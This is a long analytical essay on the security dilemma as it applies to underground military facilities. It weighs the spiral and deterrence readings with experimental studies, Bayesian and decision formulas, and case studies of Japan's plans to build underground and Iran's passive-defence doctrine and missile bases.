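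Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran experiments in the same two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023 and had no more success in reducing suspicion. They prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: economic ties, nuclear weapons, the threat each side poses to the other, and the ability to tell defensive arms from offensive ones. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The result for the last prompt matters for burial because a tunnel is about as defensive as a military measure can be, so one might hope that a rival would find it less threatening.

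Empathy had a better effect in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, an experiment with 6,292 respondents in three waves. Prompts to adopt another state's perspective modestly raised support for cooperating with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation, but only among people with weak party loyalties. The questions were about making agreements, whereas the two scenarios in the China–US experiment were about conflict, which may explain much of the difference in results.

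None of these experiments asked about tunnels, and the respondents were ordinary citizens, not the officials who decide whether to bomb a site. Other work by Kertzer gives some reason to think that officials react similarly. One study compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, given to both political elites and the public, and found that scholars overstate how much the two differ. In separate experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, so discussing a site in committee may not correct a first impression.

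That first impression probably favours the deterrence reading. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition leads people to stand firm and retaliate, while careful analysis leads them towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and a study of texts by American foreign-policy officials during the Cold War. They do not consider the intuition foolish, since it helped humans deal with real aggressors in the past.

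Another experiment shows how firmness can make it harder for a frightened rival to give way. In 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about leaders who made concessions in a territorial crisis, according to *Professor Kai QUEK*, a University of Hong Kong page on Quek's research. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader accepted United Nations mediation, or cited China's peaceful identity or the harm conflict would do to its development. Approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. A government willing to stop digging might face the same reaction at home if it stopped under threat of bombing.

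### Rivals that are both frightened and ambitious

The example assumed that State B was peaceful. The main objection to the spiral reading is that a state can be frightened and expansionist at once. If B is both and A reassures it, B may use the time to finish its weapon.

Glaser deals with this by separating how greedy a rival is from how insecure it feels, two features that Jervis's models tie together. "Greedy" means roughly the same as "expansionist", but Glaser prefers it because a state that is content with its borders may still seize territory for safety, and "expansionist" doesn't distinguish that motive from greed. The deterrence model describes a rival that is greedy and secure, and the spiral model describes one that is insecure but not greedy. Neither covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which Glaser considers the most important omission. Greed and insecurity are matters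 of degree, and each can increase the other. For example, a state may provoke others into an alliance by its own aggression, fail to see why the alliance formed, and conclude that it is surrounded.

When a rival is both greedy and insecure, threats to its buried site increase its fear, and concessions may reward its ambition. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) calls deterrence the standard prescription for a greedy state but warns that the answer to an insecure one is less simple. A defender facing a rival that is both needs to deter it without frightening it more than necessary. In the 1992 article, Glaser notes that wanting to reduce a rival's insecurity counts against offensive military doctrines but does not rule them out. A purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even if the defender adopts it alone.

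For a buried plant, this would mean threatening severe punishment for breakout while making clear that A will not bomb the plant in the meantime. A could also strengthen its own defences so that B would gain less from a breakout. B would then have less reason to bury its facilities, and A would still be resisting B's ambitions. The policy is difficult because A must give up the preventive strike while it might still work, and B must believe that A has done so. Glaser also mentions a harsher alternative for a state that wants to force a change and not only prevent one. The state can deliberately make its rival less secure, then offer to remove the threat in return for what it wants. That works only if the rival believes the offer, which is the problem Pauly identified.

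Glaser points out that being unsure whether B is frightened or greedy differs in principle from being sure that B is both, but that the two situations can call for the same policy. This is somewhat reassuring for an observer who has only a picture of a hillside, although hedging has greater drawbacks than responding to a rival whose motives are clear.

Separating greed from insecurity also changes what would count as evidence against the spiral reading. Some historians argue that Germany wanted expansion and deliberately provoked the First World War. Glaser replies that this refutes the spiral model only if they also show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war. Similarly, if an inspector found weapons work inside a tunnel, it would show that the owner wanted a bomb, but the owner might have wanted it out of fear.

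## How an observer can test the two readings

Governments of many kinds build underground, so an observer cannot tell from a tunnel alone whether a state is frightened or ambitious. According to a 2001 report to the US Congress, intelligence agencies suspected there were more than 10,000 potential hard or buried targets worldwide. Richelson (2012), in *Underground Facilities*, describes grain stores, leaders' bunkers, aircraft hangars, missile silos and weapons plants. Some belonged to states with little prospect of conquering other countries. In 1968 American analysts used satellite images to identify underground aircraft shelters at Bihać in Yugoslavia, which had joined neither Cold War alliance.

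### Japan's plans to dig

Japan is a useful current case because it publishes its plans and most Western governments regard its aims as defensive. Alert 5's *Japan to protect five air bases from electromagnetic pulse attack* (2023) reported that the defence ministry would move army and navy headquarters underground at four sites in Okinawa and Kyushu by fiscal year 2028, in case of a crisis such as one over Taiwan. The ministry has since widened the programme, and its *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (3)* (2026) proposes "hardening, undergrounding, and dispersing facilities" and illustrates buried command headquarters and ammunition depots, aircraft shelters and scattered parking pads.

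The war that began in Iran in February 2026 gave supporters of underground military facilities a new argument. In *The Case for Underground Defense*, published by the Institute of Geoeconomics that July, the Tokyo researcher Rintaro Inoue urged Japan to learn from Iran, the weaker side in the war. Iran reportedly kept around 70 per cent of its missile arsenal through sustained bombing. American strikes collapsed tunnel entrances and trapped launchers inside, but Iran began reopening the entrances once the strikes eased. Repairing a tunnel often costs less than the surveillance and repeat strikes needed to keep it shut. Inoue wants Japan to move key assets into tunnel networks and prepare to recover buried launchers quickly, so that China would face the same expense. Inoue also argues that an enemy has less reason to strike first if its target can absorb an initial attack.

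China's armed forces interpret Japan's wider defence plans very differently. In June, their English-language website published *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026). In December, China Military's *Japan pushes security policy revision to systematically advance "remilitarization"* (2026) described Japan's plans for "sustained combat capability" as preparation for a protracted war of attrition. Japan's defence ministry also talks about a long war, but says it must leave no room for the belief that prolonging a conflict would let an invasion succeed. Only observers who accept Japan's account of its aims can therefore use it as an example of a security-seeking state that builds underground. Those observers must allow that a threatened state may well do so without wanting to expand.

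### Five things to check

The table assumes a security-seeking owner for the spiral reading and an expansionist one for the deterrence reading.

| Test | Question | Spiral reading predicts | Deterrence reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did work begin before or after the threat? | After | Before |
| Breadth | Does burial cover many sectors or one capability? | Many, including civilian ones | Mainly the capability needed for aggression or breakout |
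| Contents | Do the contents fit only an offensive use? | No | Yes |
| Openness | Has the owner declared the site and let inspectors in? | Yes, unless this would help an attacker | No, or only after others find it |
| Response | Does digging slow when threats recede? | Yes | No, and it may speed up |

Each prediction can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the owner's aims.

### Timing and breadth

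Satellite images often show roughly when digging began, but timing cannot always distinguish the two readings, because an expansionist state can also fear bombs. In August 1943, Germany decided to move production of its V-2 rocket underground near Nordhausen because of Allied air attacks. The burial followed the threat, as the spiral reading predicts, even though Germany had started the war.

Digging that comes before any threat is more suspicious, though a cautious government may act early. Japan, for example, planned its underground headquarters for a Taiwan crisis that had not happened. Observers can also get the order wrong. A reader of only Inoue's article might date Japan's interest in burial to the Iran war, more than three years too late. A threat may also be a response to a secret weapons programme that foreign intelligence has found but not made public. The public record would then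 show the threat and the later tunnel, but not the programme that preceded both.

Protection across a whole country is harder to fake than protection of one plant because it takes much more work. *Japan to Secure Missile Shelters for All Residents by 2030* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the Japanese cabinet adopted a policy in March 2026 of securing temporary shelters for all residents at the municipal level by 2030. *Japan aims to use more underground facilities* (Viet Nam News, 2026) reports that the government gave the threats from China and North Korea as its reason. Together with the headquarters and depots, the shelter policy makes Japan look like a country that expects to be attacked.

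However, the number of shelters overstates the effort. Japan had designated about 61,000 by April 2025, with room for 155 per cent of the population, but *Japan to designate more underground shelters* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that only about 4,000 were underground. Designating an existing underground car park also costs far less than digging a new shelter.

Broad protection can also help a state that plans to start a war, since it will need to survive retaliation. According to Winston Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not enter German territory. They would then change their foreign policies. The forts were defensive, but they would make it safer for Germany to threaten its other neighbours.

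Narrow burial may be innocent as well. A poor state might be able to afford only one deep tunnel, and would sensibly use it for whatever its enemies seem most likely to bomb. If those enemies keep threatening only its nuclear plants, they have helped produce the narrow pattern they find suspicious.

### Contents and openness

A few underground works have an obviously offensive purpose. North Korea dug tunnels under the demilitarised zone that would let its troops enter South Korea. The direction of the tunnels shows their purpose, whatever fears led North Korea to want them. The purpose of most sites is less clear. The missile launchers that Inoue wants to protect could sink an invasion fleet, but missiles can also support an attack.

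Richelson explains that to find out what a site holds, analysts first have to confirm that it exists, then work out its mission, and then learn its layout, staff, equipment and output. Images show excavated rock and entrances. Intercepted communications may reveal the mission, and foreign construction workers can describe what they built. Other instruments detect ground vibrations, magnetic fields from machinery or chemicals escaping from the site. An observer who has confirmed only that a site exists can't yet use the contents test.

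Even a correct judgement about a facility's purpose can become out of date. Iraq built the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad as an air raid shelter during its war with Iran, and later converted it into a military command centre. In 1991 it served as both, with senior officers using it for communications while selected civilians slept on the top floor. Its bombing on 13 February killed a number of those civilians.

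Openness may be no better as a test. An owner with a peaceful site has something to gain by showing it, but secrecy and protection usually come together. When the US Defense Department reported in 1996 that Libya was building a chemical weapons plant under a mountain near Tarhunah, it noted that going underground "masks its activities and increases its survivability in case of an attack".

A harmless owner also takes a risk by opening up. Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) argues that a security-seeking state often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove its motives. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent when bombers are within range than when nobody is threatening an attack. Japan's published drawings are weak evidence of good intent, because a sketch of an underground headquarters is of almost no use to an attacker.

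An observer can learn more from this test by distinguishing a declaration the owner volunteered from one it made after being caught. It also helps to know whether inspectors can return at short notice, because an expansionist state could clean up one hall for one visit but would find it harder to hide weapons work for years.

### Response to threats and to reassurance

Both readings predict faster digging after an attack equally well, because an attack gives a security-seeking owner and an expansionist owner more reason to dig. The new digging is therefore not proof of either reading.

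The two kinds of state should behave more differently when threats recede. A state that dug because it was afraid has less reason to pay for the work. An expansionist state still has its programme, and may use the lull to finish the tunnel. To test this, the observer has to offer some reassurance first and then watch how the state responds.

The result can still mislead. A frightened owner may keep building because it does not believe the reassurance, faces a second enemy that has offered none, or has already spent most of the money for a tunnel. A halt is ambiguous too. In 1966 China began Project 816, an underground plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant in Chongqing, and in 1982 it abandoned the site about 85 per cent complete. China's relations with the United States had improved greatly by then, but its relations with the Soviet Union were still poor, and the halt alone does not show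 whether China was less afraid or had changed its priorities.

According to reports in late June 1996, construction at Tarhunah had stopped, about two months after the Defense Department publicised it. If so, exposure and pressure may have worked, as the deterrence reading would predict. But Richelson cautions that the reports may have meant only that there was no activity outside the site.

An expansionist state may also pause to win trust. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) notes that the less a concession matters militarily, the more easily an aggressor can make it too. A persuasive concession must therefore be risky enough to put off an aggressor but not so risky that a security-seeking state refuses to make it.

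In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this idea in a laboratory with a version of Kydd's two-round game. Each player is benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile player gets 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 whatever its type, and the defector gets 1 if benign or 2 if hostile. If both defect, both get 0. First-round payoffs are multiplied by a weight, α.

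The payoffs determine how large a useful concession must be. Let t be the probability each player assigns to the other being benign, and suppose t < 1/2. A hostile player can fake goodwill in round one and exploit a trusting partner in round two, which gains it 2t on average. By faking, it gives up α, the weight on round one, because defecting in that round would earn it 1 more before weighting, whatever the other player did. It therefore stops faking once α is above 2t. A benign player that cooperates in round one gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if not, but cooperating also makes possible an average gain of 2t in round two. It will take this risk if α is below 2t / (1 − 2t).

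When t is 0.2, cooperation reveals a benign player if the first round is worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the second. When t is 0.1, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent. In theory a suitable first step always exists, but the more the players distrust each other, the smaller it must be and the narrower the range of sizes that work.

The participants followed the theory only in part. Benign players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the most credible signals left considerable doubt, and pairs of benign players often kept competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially less likely, although in theory players could have overcome it by choosing smaller stakes.

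Stopping work on one spare entrance to a buried site would probably be too small a concession to prove anything. Filling in the only deep hall while foreign bombers stand ready would be too dangerous for almost any owner. A pause of some months at the main site, with inspectors watching and the other side holding back its forces, might fall between the two. If the owner kept digging under those conditions, that would be evidence that it is not harmless, though the laboratory results suggest that some harmless owners would also keep digging.

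### How much a tunnel should change the estimate

An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to see how much burial should count. Suppose the observer initially gives a 0.3 probability that the rival is expansionist, and thinks that an expansionist state would bury its facility with probability 0.9. The observer also needs to estimate how often a security-seeking state would do the same. If that probability is b, the chance that a rival with a tunnel is expansionist is

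(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × b)

Suppose first that the rival is under threat and b is 0.7. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be expansionist, and 270 of those would dig. The other 700 would be security-seeking, and 490 of those would dig. Expansionist states would own 270 of the 760 tunnels, so seeing a tunnel would raise the observer's estimate that the rival is expansionist only slightly, from 30 to about 36 per cent.

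A security-seeking state has much less reason to dig if nobody has threatened it, so suppose b is 0.1. Then only 70 of the 700 security-seeking states would have tunnels, and the same 270 expansionist states would make up about 79 per cent of all the states with tunnels.

The observer's threats therefore make burial less informative. They also make an unburied plant less reassuring. A rival that leaves its plant on the surface has about a 5 per cent chance of being expansionist if it is not under threat, and a 12.5 per cent chance if it is.

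These probabilities are invented, and an observer could reasonably choose others, but the direction of the effect is more dependable. It holds whenever a threat raises a security-seeking state's chance of digging by a larger proportion than an expansionist state's, which is likely if expansionist states would nearly always dig anyway. The observer also needs an honest list of threats, including those from its own allies.

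The same method shows why reassurance is a better test than attack. Take the threatened rival, with an estimated 36 per cent chance of being expansionist. If both types of state would dig faster after a strike with probability 0.9, faster digging leaves the estimate unchanged. But suppose a security-seeking state would slow down after reassurance with probability 0.6, and an expansionist one with probability 0.2. The estimate then falls to 16 per cent if the digging slows and rises to 52 per cent if it doesn't.

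More tests help only if each brings new information. Suppose the threatened rival also keeps inspectors out, and the observer thinks an expansionist state would do this with probability 0.9 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.6. The estimated probability that the rival is expansionist rises from 36 to 45 per cent. But the fear that makes a security-seeking state dig may also make it refuse inspectors. If nine in ten of the security-seeking states that dig would also keep inspectors out, the same rate as for expansionist states, the refusal adds no information and the estimate should stay at 36 per cent.

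Officials do not always revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under presidents Carter and Reagan. The evidence best fitted a theory that leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different things. Leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. Even when a rival sacrifices something to reassure them, more hawkish leaders tend to dismiss it as a trick or a result of economic trouble. Agencies give priority to counting weapons, which they know how to do.

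An agency might estimate tunnel depth very well but say little about whether the digging slowed after a threat was withdrawn. A hawkish leader might then explain away a pause that did occur. An observer can partly guard against these distortions by writing down, before offering reassurance, what kind of pause would change their estimate of which reading is right, and by how much.

### From an estimate to a policy

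The observer still has to decide what to do, and either choice can be a mistake. Schaub gives examples of both. When the American ambassador met Saddam Hussein on 25 July 1990, she did not convey that the United States would defend Kuwait by force if necessary, and Iraq invaded eight days later. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the opposite error. He believed that the United States was about to overthrow the Cuban government, so he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to deter an American attempt, and provoked a crisis.

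Let A be the loss from accommodating a state that turns out to be expansionist, and F the loss from firmness towards one that turns out to be security-seeking. If p is the probability that the rival is expansionist, accommodation has an expected loss of pA and firmness has one of (1 − p)F. Firmness is the better choice when

p > F / (A + F)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. An observer who sees a threatened rival dig should accommodate the rival, because 36 per cent is below the threshold. If the rival was not under threat, the observer should be firm, because 79 per cent is above the threshold. The policies are opposite even though the tunnel, the initial suspicion and the losses are the same in both cases.

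The threat makes this difference only when A is between about a quarter of F and 1.8 times F. Many governments would put a rival's nuclear breakout far above that range. If A is five times F, the threshold is 17 per cent, below the observer's starting estimate of 30 per cent, so the observer would have chosen firmness before the digging began. It disagrees with advocates of reassurance mainly about the size of the losses, and better evidence about the tunnel would not change its choice unless that evidence brought its estimate below 17 per cent.

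The formula sets no deadline for the decision. In practice, the observer may soon lose the chance to act, as advocates of the zone of immunity argued. Accommodation then becomes harder to reverse, which raises A. If A doubles from its equal-loss value, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and an estimate of 36 per cent now favours firmness. The observer therefore needs good evidence for the deadline, since a false deadline can change the policy without any new information about the rival.

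The formula also assumes that firmness always works against an expansionist state. If firmness prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold with equal losses rises from 50 to 67 per cent. For an observer relying on air strikes, the threshold falls while the tunnel is unfinished, because the deadline is approaching, and rises again once the hall is too deep to destroy, because strikes are then less likely to succeed.

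Real governments have more than two options. They can demand inspections, limit their own forces, or combine deterrence with restraint. A rival that is both frightened and ambitious may also impose some of each loss whichever policy they choose. Firmness has a further drawback that F can easily omit. If the observer threatens a rival that had felt safe, the observer will learn less from the rival's next tunnel.

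## Iran's passive-defence doctrine and its origins

Iran's tunnels are part of a national policy that its government calls passive defence. Officials have explained the policy in laws, speeches and public handbooks since the early 2000s, so observers can compare its stated purpose with what Iran has dug. But the public record is incomplete. Robert Czulda, of the University of Lodz in Poland, points out that Iran classifies its war plans, so outsiders have to reconstruct its military doctrine from fragments. Much of the public material also comes from the officials who run the policy, who have good reason to praise it.

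### What the doctrine requires

Iran's legal definition of passive defence appears in *آیین نامه اجرایی ماده ۵۸ قانون احکام دائمی* (2018), the Armed Forces General Staff's regulations for applying a permanent law on the subject. The regulations define it as unarmed measures that increase deterrence, reduce vulnerability, keep essential activities going, strengthen national stability and make a crisis easier to manage when an enemy threatens or attacks. Unarmed measures can deter because the attacker destroys less and the defender keeps more weapons to fire back.

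The regulations grade sites by how much harm their loss would do. Losing a "vital" site would do the country irreparable damage or disrupt ordinary life, while losing an "important" one would cause problems or disrupt life for part of the population. "Sensitive" sites fall in between. Every ministry and state company, including the national oil company and the central bank, must grade its own sites and pay to protect them. The duty extends to projects still under study. Schools, seminaries, the state broadcaster and the Red Crescent must also teach the public how to limit the harm from war.

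In *Passive Defense Measures in Saving Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal*, Atashjameh (2024) classifies the physical measures using categories from a US military manual. Tunnels and bunkers count as hardening. Redundancy means keeping backups, so that losing one unit or site does not disable the whole force. Iran's size and mountain ranges help with dispersal. For concealment, Iran mounts some missiles on ten-wheel commercial trucks, and in 2020 it unveiled "missile farms", where missiles lie buried and ready to launch. Recovery means restoring a unit after an attack, for example by digging out a blocked entrance.

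Iranian officials describe the doctrine more loosely. In IRNA's *Passive defense underpins infrastructural resilience, social stability* (2025), Abdolrahim Mousavi, then chief of the armed forces general staff, named its principles as forecasting, prevention and preemption. He was talking about reducing vulnerability and keeping services running, so "preemption" here does not mean attacking first.

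Some of the measures do not involve building underground. *Iran in Preparations, Deployment to Withstand Possible Attack by West* (Savyon and Mansharof, 2008) collects Iranian statements for the Middle East Media Research Institute, which translates the region's press. A Revolutionary Guards weekly suggested copying data onto microfilm in case electromagnetic bombs wiped the computers. Another official proposal was to build gas pipelines to neighbouring countries, which would then have their own interest in the safety of Iran's energy industry.

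### Who runs it

In 2003 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ordered the armed forces to identify the country's vulnerabilities and suggest ways to reduce them. That October, after the American invasion of Iraq, Iran founded the National Passive Defense Organization, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran's Passive Defense Organization*. The organisation drafts rules for approval by the Permanent Committee for Passive Defense and checks that others follow them. The chief of the general staff chairs the committee, whose members include the ministers of defence and the interior and the head of parliament's national security commission.

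Gholamreza Jalali, a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guards, has been both head of the organisation and secretary of the committee. The Washington Institute dates his leadership from September 2015, but Savyon and Mansharof quoted him as the organisation's chairman in 2008. He has therefore supplied much of the public explanation of the doctrine for most of its history.

Guards and members of the Basij, a volunteer militia under their command, fill most of the organisation's posts. Jalali said in 2008 that the Basij would in effect manage the home front in wartime, working through regional councils under the provincial governors. The councils resemble another Iranian arrangement, "mosaic defence". The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) describes a reorganisation of the Guards, announced in 2005, into 31 commands that can keep fighting if an enemy kills the national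 leadership. Passive defence, by contrast, is meant to keep facilities and public services working.

### Pilkington's account of why Iran adopted it

Aaron Pilkington, whom Defense One lists as a US Air Force analyst of Middle East affairs, wrote the first study to trace how the committee and the organisation developed. In the study, a 2024 doctoral dissertation at the University of Denver, Pilkington examines why Iran adopted passive defence and why it protected some fields before others. Pilkington used process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a single case step by step and checks whether each step fits the proposed cause. Dates alone cannot establish that a threat led Iran to build a tunnel, but an order that responds to the threat helps to connect them. The dissertation covers 2002 to 2024 and concentrates on critical junctures, the moments when a decision set the policy on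 a new course.

Pilkington finds that Iran's senior leaders saw American military operations after September 2001, together with hostile American foreign and economic policy, as a threat to the regime's existence. They saw the Green Movement, the mass protests that followed Iran's disputed 2009 presidential election, as another. These threats explain the order in which the doctrine spread. In 2003 Khamenei ordered the Guards to protect military facilities and operations first. Under Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, president from 2005 to 2013, the doctrine spread to the economy, and Khamenei later called for a "resistance economy" built on the same principles. After 2009 it spread to cyber operations and to what officials call cultural security. Over two decades Khamenei and parliament gave the committee and the organisation power to make ministries, provinces and cities comply, in fields as varied as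 biotechnology, education and urban planning.

Progress was uneven because Iran's factions disagreed about how serious and urgent the threats were. Some presidents and ministries advanced the policy, while others delayed it. Pilkington also concludes that passive defence was a key way the Guards rose to the top of Iran's political hierarchy. This fits Glaser's point about threats shifting power inside a rival government.

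The Guards' rise also suggests a motive for digging that neither reading includes. The Guards own Khatam al-Anbiya, a construction company that Atashjameh names as a leading builder of underground nuclear and military facilities. An organisation that gains contracts and authority from tunnels may want to keep digging after a threat recedes. An observer using the response test could then mistake this bureaucratic interest for an expansionist aim.

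Pilkington's starting point affects how much the main finding can show. The dissertation uses a neoclassical realist model, which explains policy as a response to foreign pressure, shaped by domestic politics. The model is rooted in defensive realism, the theory that states mostly seek security and that attempts to expand usually provoke resistance. Pilkington therefore looks first for a threat that could have prompted each new policy. The model's other factors are outside help, urgency, threat assessment, capacity and factional politics. It does not include a wish to dominate the region. A researcher who assumed that Iran was expansionist might accept the same dates and argue that Iran was protecting the means to expand. The sequence of sectors is harder to explain that way, because a plan for expansion gives no obvious reason why cultural security should have become urgent after 2009.

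Iranian officials were giving similar reasons long before the dissertation. Mohammad Ali Jafari, then commander of the Guards, said in 2007 that the new circumstances Iran had faced since 2003 made the plan necessary. Jalali argued that the United States now fought to change regimes rather than to occupy land, and would bomb infrastructure until the population rebelled. By his figures, smart bombs made up 15 per cent of the munitions in the first American war against Iraq and 85 per cent in the 2003 war. Greater accuracy would make any fixed surface site easier to destroy.

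These statements are fairly good evidence of fear, because several appeared in Persian in a weekly for the Guards and the Basij rather than in appeals to foreign diplomats. But commanders who wanted money and volunteers also had reason to stress the danger.

### The missile bases under the mountains

Iran's best-known protected sites are its underground missile bases, which officials call "missile cities". The first are older than the doctrine. Atashjameh dates Iran's initial attempts to 1993, when an agreement with North Korea led to the building of up to 18 missile bunkers. According to Anvari's *Atlas of Iran's Missile Cities* (2026), Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf had further depots dug in the Zagros Mountains while he commanded the Guards' air force under President Mohammad Khatami (1997–2005). Iran showed one of the bases to the public in 2015.

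Sanctions and arms embargoes kept Iran from modernising its air force, so it relied on missiles as a cheaper way to threaten distant targets. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the missile force until Israel killed him in 2025, also headed its construction work. In The Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground missile cities battered but still firing* (2026), Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris recounts that Hajizadeh visited North Korea, saw its underground silos and concluded that Iran could protect its missiles this way even if it lacked air defences. In 2019 he said that production lines were protected as well as silos and stores.

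The bases came under heavy attack in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Atashjameh (2025), in *Ballistic Missile Launchers*, reports that Netanyahu claimed Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers, while Israeli military officials estimated about two-thirds. But Jalali said that November that almost all the underground missile infrastructure was intact and that only some access points had suffered minor damage, according to Iran International's *Iran passive defense chief says underground missile sites largely intact* (2025). Both accounts could be roughly true, because a launcher has to leave its tunnel to fire, so Israel could destroy many launchers without reaching the underground chambers. Atashjameh also thinks that Iran can replace launchers quickly, since it builds many of them on ordinary truck chassis and makes the parts at separate sites.

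The war that began in February 2026 was a longer test, with 40 days of American and Israeli bombing. Israel said in April that most Iranian launchers were out of operation. American intelligence assessments reported in the US press suggested that about 70 per cent of Iran's mobile launchers and a similar share of its missiles had survived. A senior Western diplomat in Tehran thought those figures broadly right. Residents of Kermanshah province described missiles launching from places that had been bombed a few hours earlier. Grajewski thought this meant rapid digging, repairs to launch equipment or the use of decoys.

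Even with the bases, Iran could not keep firing at full strength. Sam Lair, the analyst who described the new site near Isfahan, noted that launches fell to a few dozen a day in the most intense phase of the fighting. Decker Eveleth, of the Center for Naval Analyses, explained that drones could wait above the bases near Iran's western border and hit launchers as they came out, while bases deeper inside the country required continuous operations to suppress. Lair judged that over a longer period the bases had succeeded in preserving much of the force, though this counts as success only for a country that expects to fight again.

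Grajewski called the missile strategy "a survival strategy". That description suits the spiral reading, but a force that survives can also threaten others. After weeks of bombardment, Iran was still threatening shipping and energy facilities across the Gulf. The Guards presented a new missile city in November 2026. *Inside Iran's new underground missile city* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, said Iran had moved production underground after learning from attacks on exposed sites. It linked the footage to a general's warning that Iran would answer further hostile action beyond the region. Because the warning was conditional on an attack, it was a deterrent threat, but Iran's neighbours cannot be sure that Iran will keep to the condition.

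### When the doctrine began

The doctrine as a whole fits the spiral reading well on the timing test. Iran founded its passive-defence organisation about seven months after American forces invaded Iraq, when American troops were already in Afghanistan to the east. Parliament first wrote passive defence into law in 2005. Iran made later additions after further shocks. The Green Movement used social media to organise in 2009, and the Stuxnet computer virus struck Iran's nuclear programme in 2010. The general staff set up a cyber defence headquarters in October 2011.

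The missile tunnels complicate this chronology because the earliest preceded the invasion of Iraq by a decade. They still followed a threat, since Iraq had fired missiles at Iranian cities in the war of 1980 to 1988, and Iran had fired missiles back. An observer who counts only American threats would wrongly conclude that the tunnels came before the danger and that Iran fails the test. But the American threat that officials cite to explain the doctrine became acute in 2003, so it cannot account for the first tunnels.

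The protests of 2009 raise a harder problem for the spiral reading. It recommends reassurance, but a foreign government that withdraws its bombers still cannot promise that Iranians will not protest. Jalali has blamed domestic unrest on foreign influence and accused the messaging service Telegram of instigating the protests that began in late 2017. If Iran's leaders sincerely regard protest as a form of foreign attack, they may feel threatened by the United States even when it is doing very little. Reassurance would then reduce their fear less than Van Evera's or Glaser's accounts suggest, even if Iran had no ambitions abroad.

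### How far the protection reaches

The doctrine also reaches far into civilian life, as the spiral reading predicts. In 2008 Jalali reported that Iran had prepared 45,000 schools for a possible attack. In summer 2025 the public received a handbook on military threats, Iran's Passive Defense Organization's *راهنمای عمومی آمادگی در برابر تهدیدهای نظامی* (2025). Jalali also co-wrote *Effective Strategies in Defining Critical Infrastructure Protection Principles Among UAV Threats* (Araghizadeh, Jalali Farahani and Khoramfaal, 2026), a paper on protecting infrastructure from drones. A government would have little need for these measures if it wanted only to shield a weapons programme.

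The rules cover much more than Iran has protected in practice. Jalali said in November 2025 that planning had put missile and aerospace forces first for twenty years. Civilian sectors made less progress over the same period. Cyberattacks disrupted two large banks, Sepah and Pasargad, during the June war, and Jalali said that two major banks shared a core system with unresolved weaknesses. The organisation had designed a safer model and found money for it, but other bodies had to carry it out. Tehran's shelters were metro stations, car parks and basements, which officials had avoided announcing for fear of causing panic. Iranian specialists seem to share the doubts about civilian preparation. *Preparedness Strategies for Passive Defense in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a study from the country's Supreme National Defense University, listed 23 strengths and 32 weaknesses, drawing on interviews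 and a survey of 113 academics, managers and military experts.

Iran's most expensive digging protects missiles and nuclear sites, so the country does better on the breadth test if an observer counts regulations rather than tunnels. This need not mean that the civilian programme is a pretence, since Japan's new digging is also mostly military.

Some of the organisation's wide powers also have little to do with protection from foreign attack. The Washington Institute describes the cyber headquarters as coordinating surveillance of citizens' online activity, and reports allegations that it takes part in cyberattacks. The article argues for American sanctions on the organisation, so it concentrates on the worst of its record, but Jalali's remarks about Telegram fit the description. Power over ministries, schools and networks is as useful for controlling a population as for preparing for bombing.

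### Missiles, allies and the aim of deterrence

The case for the deterrence reading depends mostly on what Iran protects and whom it helps. Atashjameh counts as many as 12 waves of missile strikes since 2017, against targets in Iraq, Syria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Israel. Iran launched all of them at night, which Atashjameh lists as a passive-defence measure because darkness makes the launchers harder to find. In these cases the measure protected forces that were attacking another country. (Some of the strikes were retaliation, including the one on Israel in April 2024.)

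The organisation's mission also extends beyond Iran's borders. Jalali said in 2017 that it worked closely with Syria, Iraq and Hezbollah. Tunnels that protect Hezbollah's rockets may help Iran deter an attack on itself, but they also make it harder for Israel to defeat a hostile force on its border.

Anvari's strongest evidence is the tombstone of Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, whom Iran calls the father of its missile industry. It reads "Here lies the man who wanted to destroy Israel." Iranian officials have long insisted that the missile programme is purely defensive. The inscription shows that the programme's leading engineer wanted more than defence, and that Iran honours him anyway. It is weaker evidence about the government's plans, because states often employ people whose views are more extreme than their policies. It also does not show that Iran would risk its own survival to destroy Israel.

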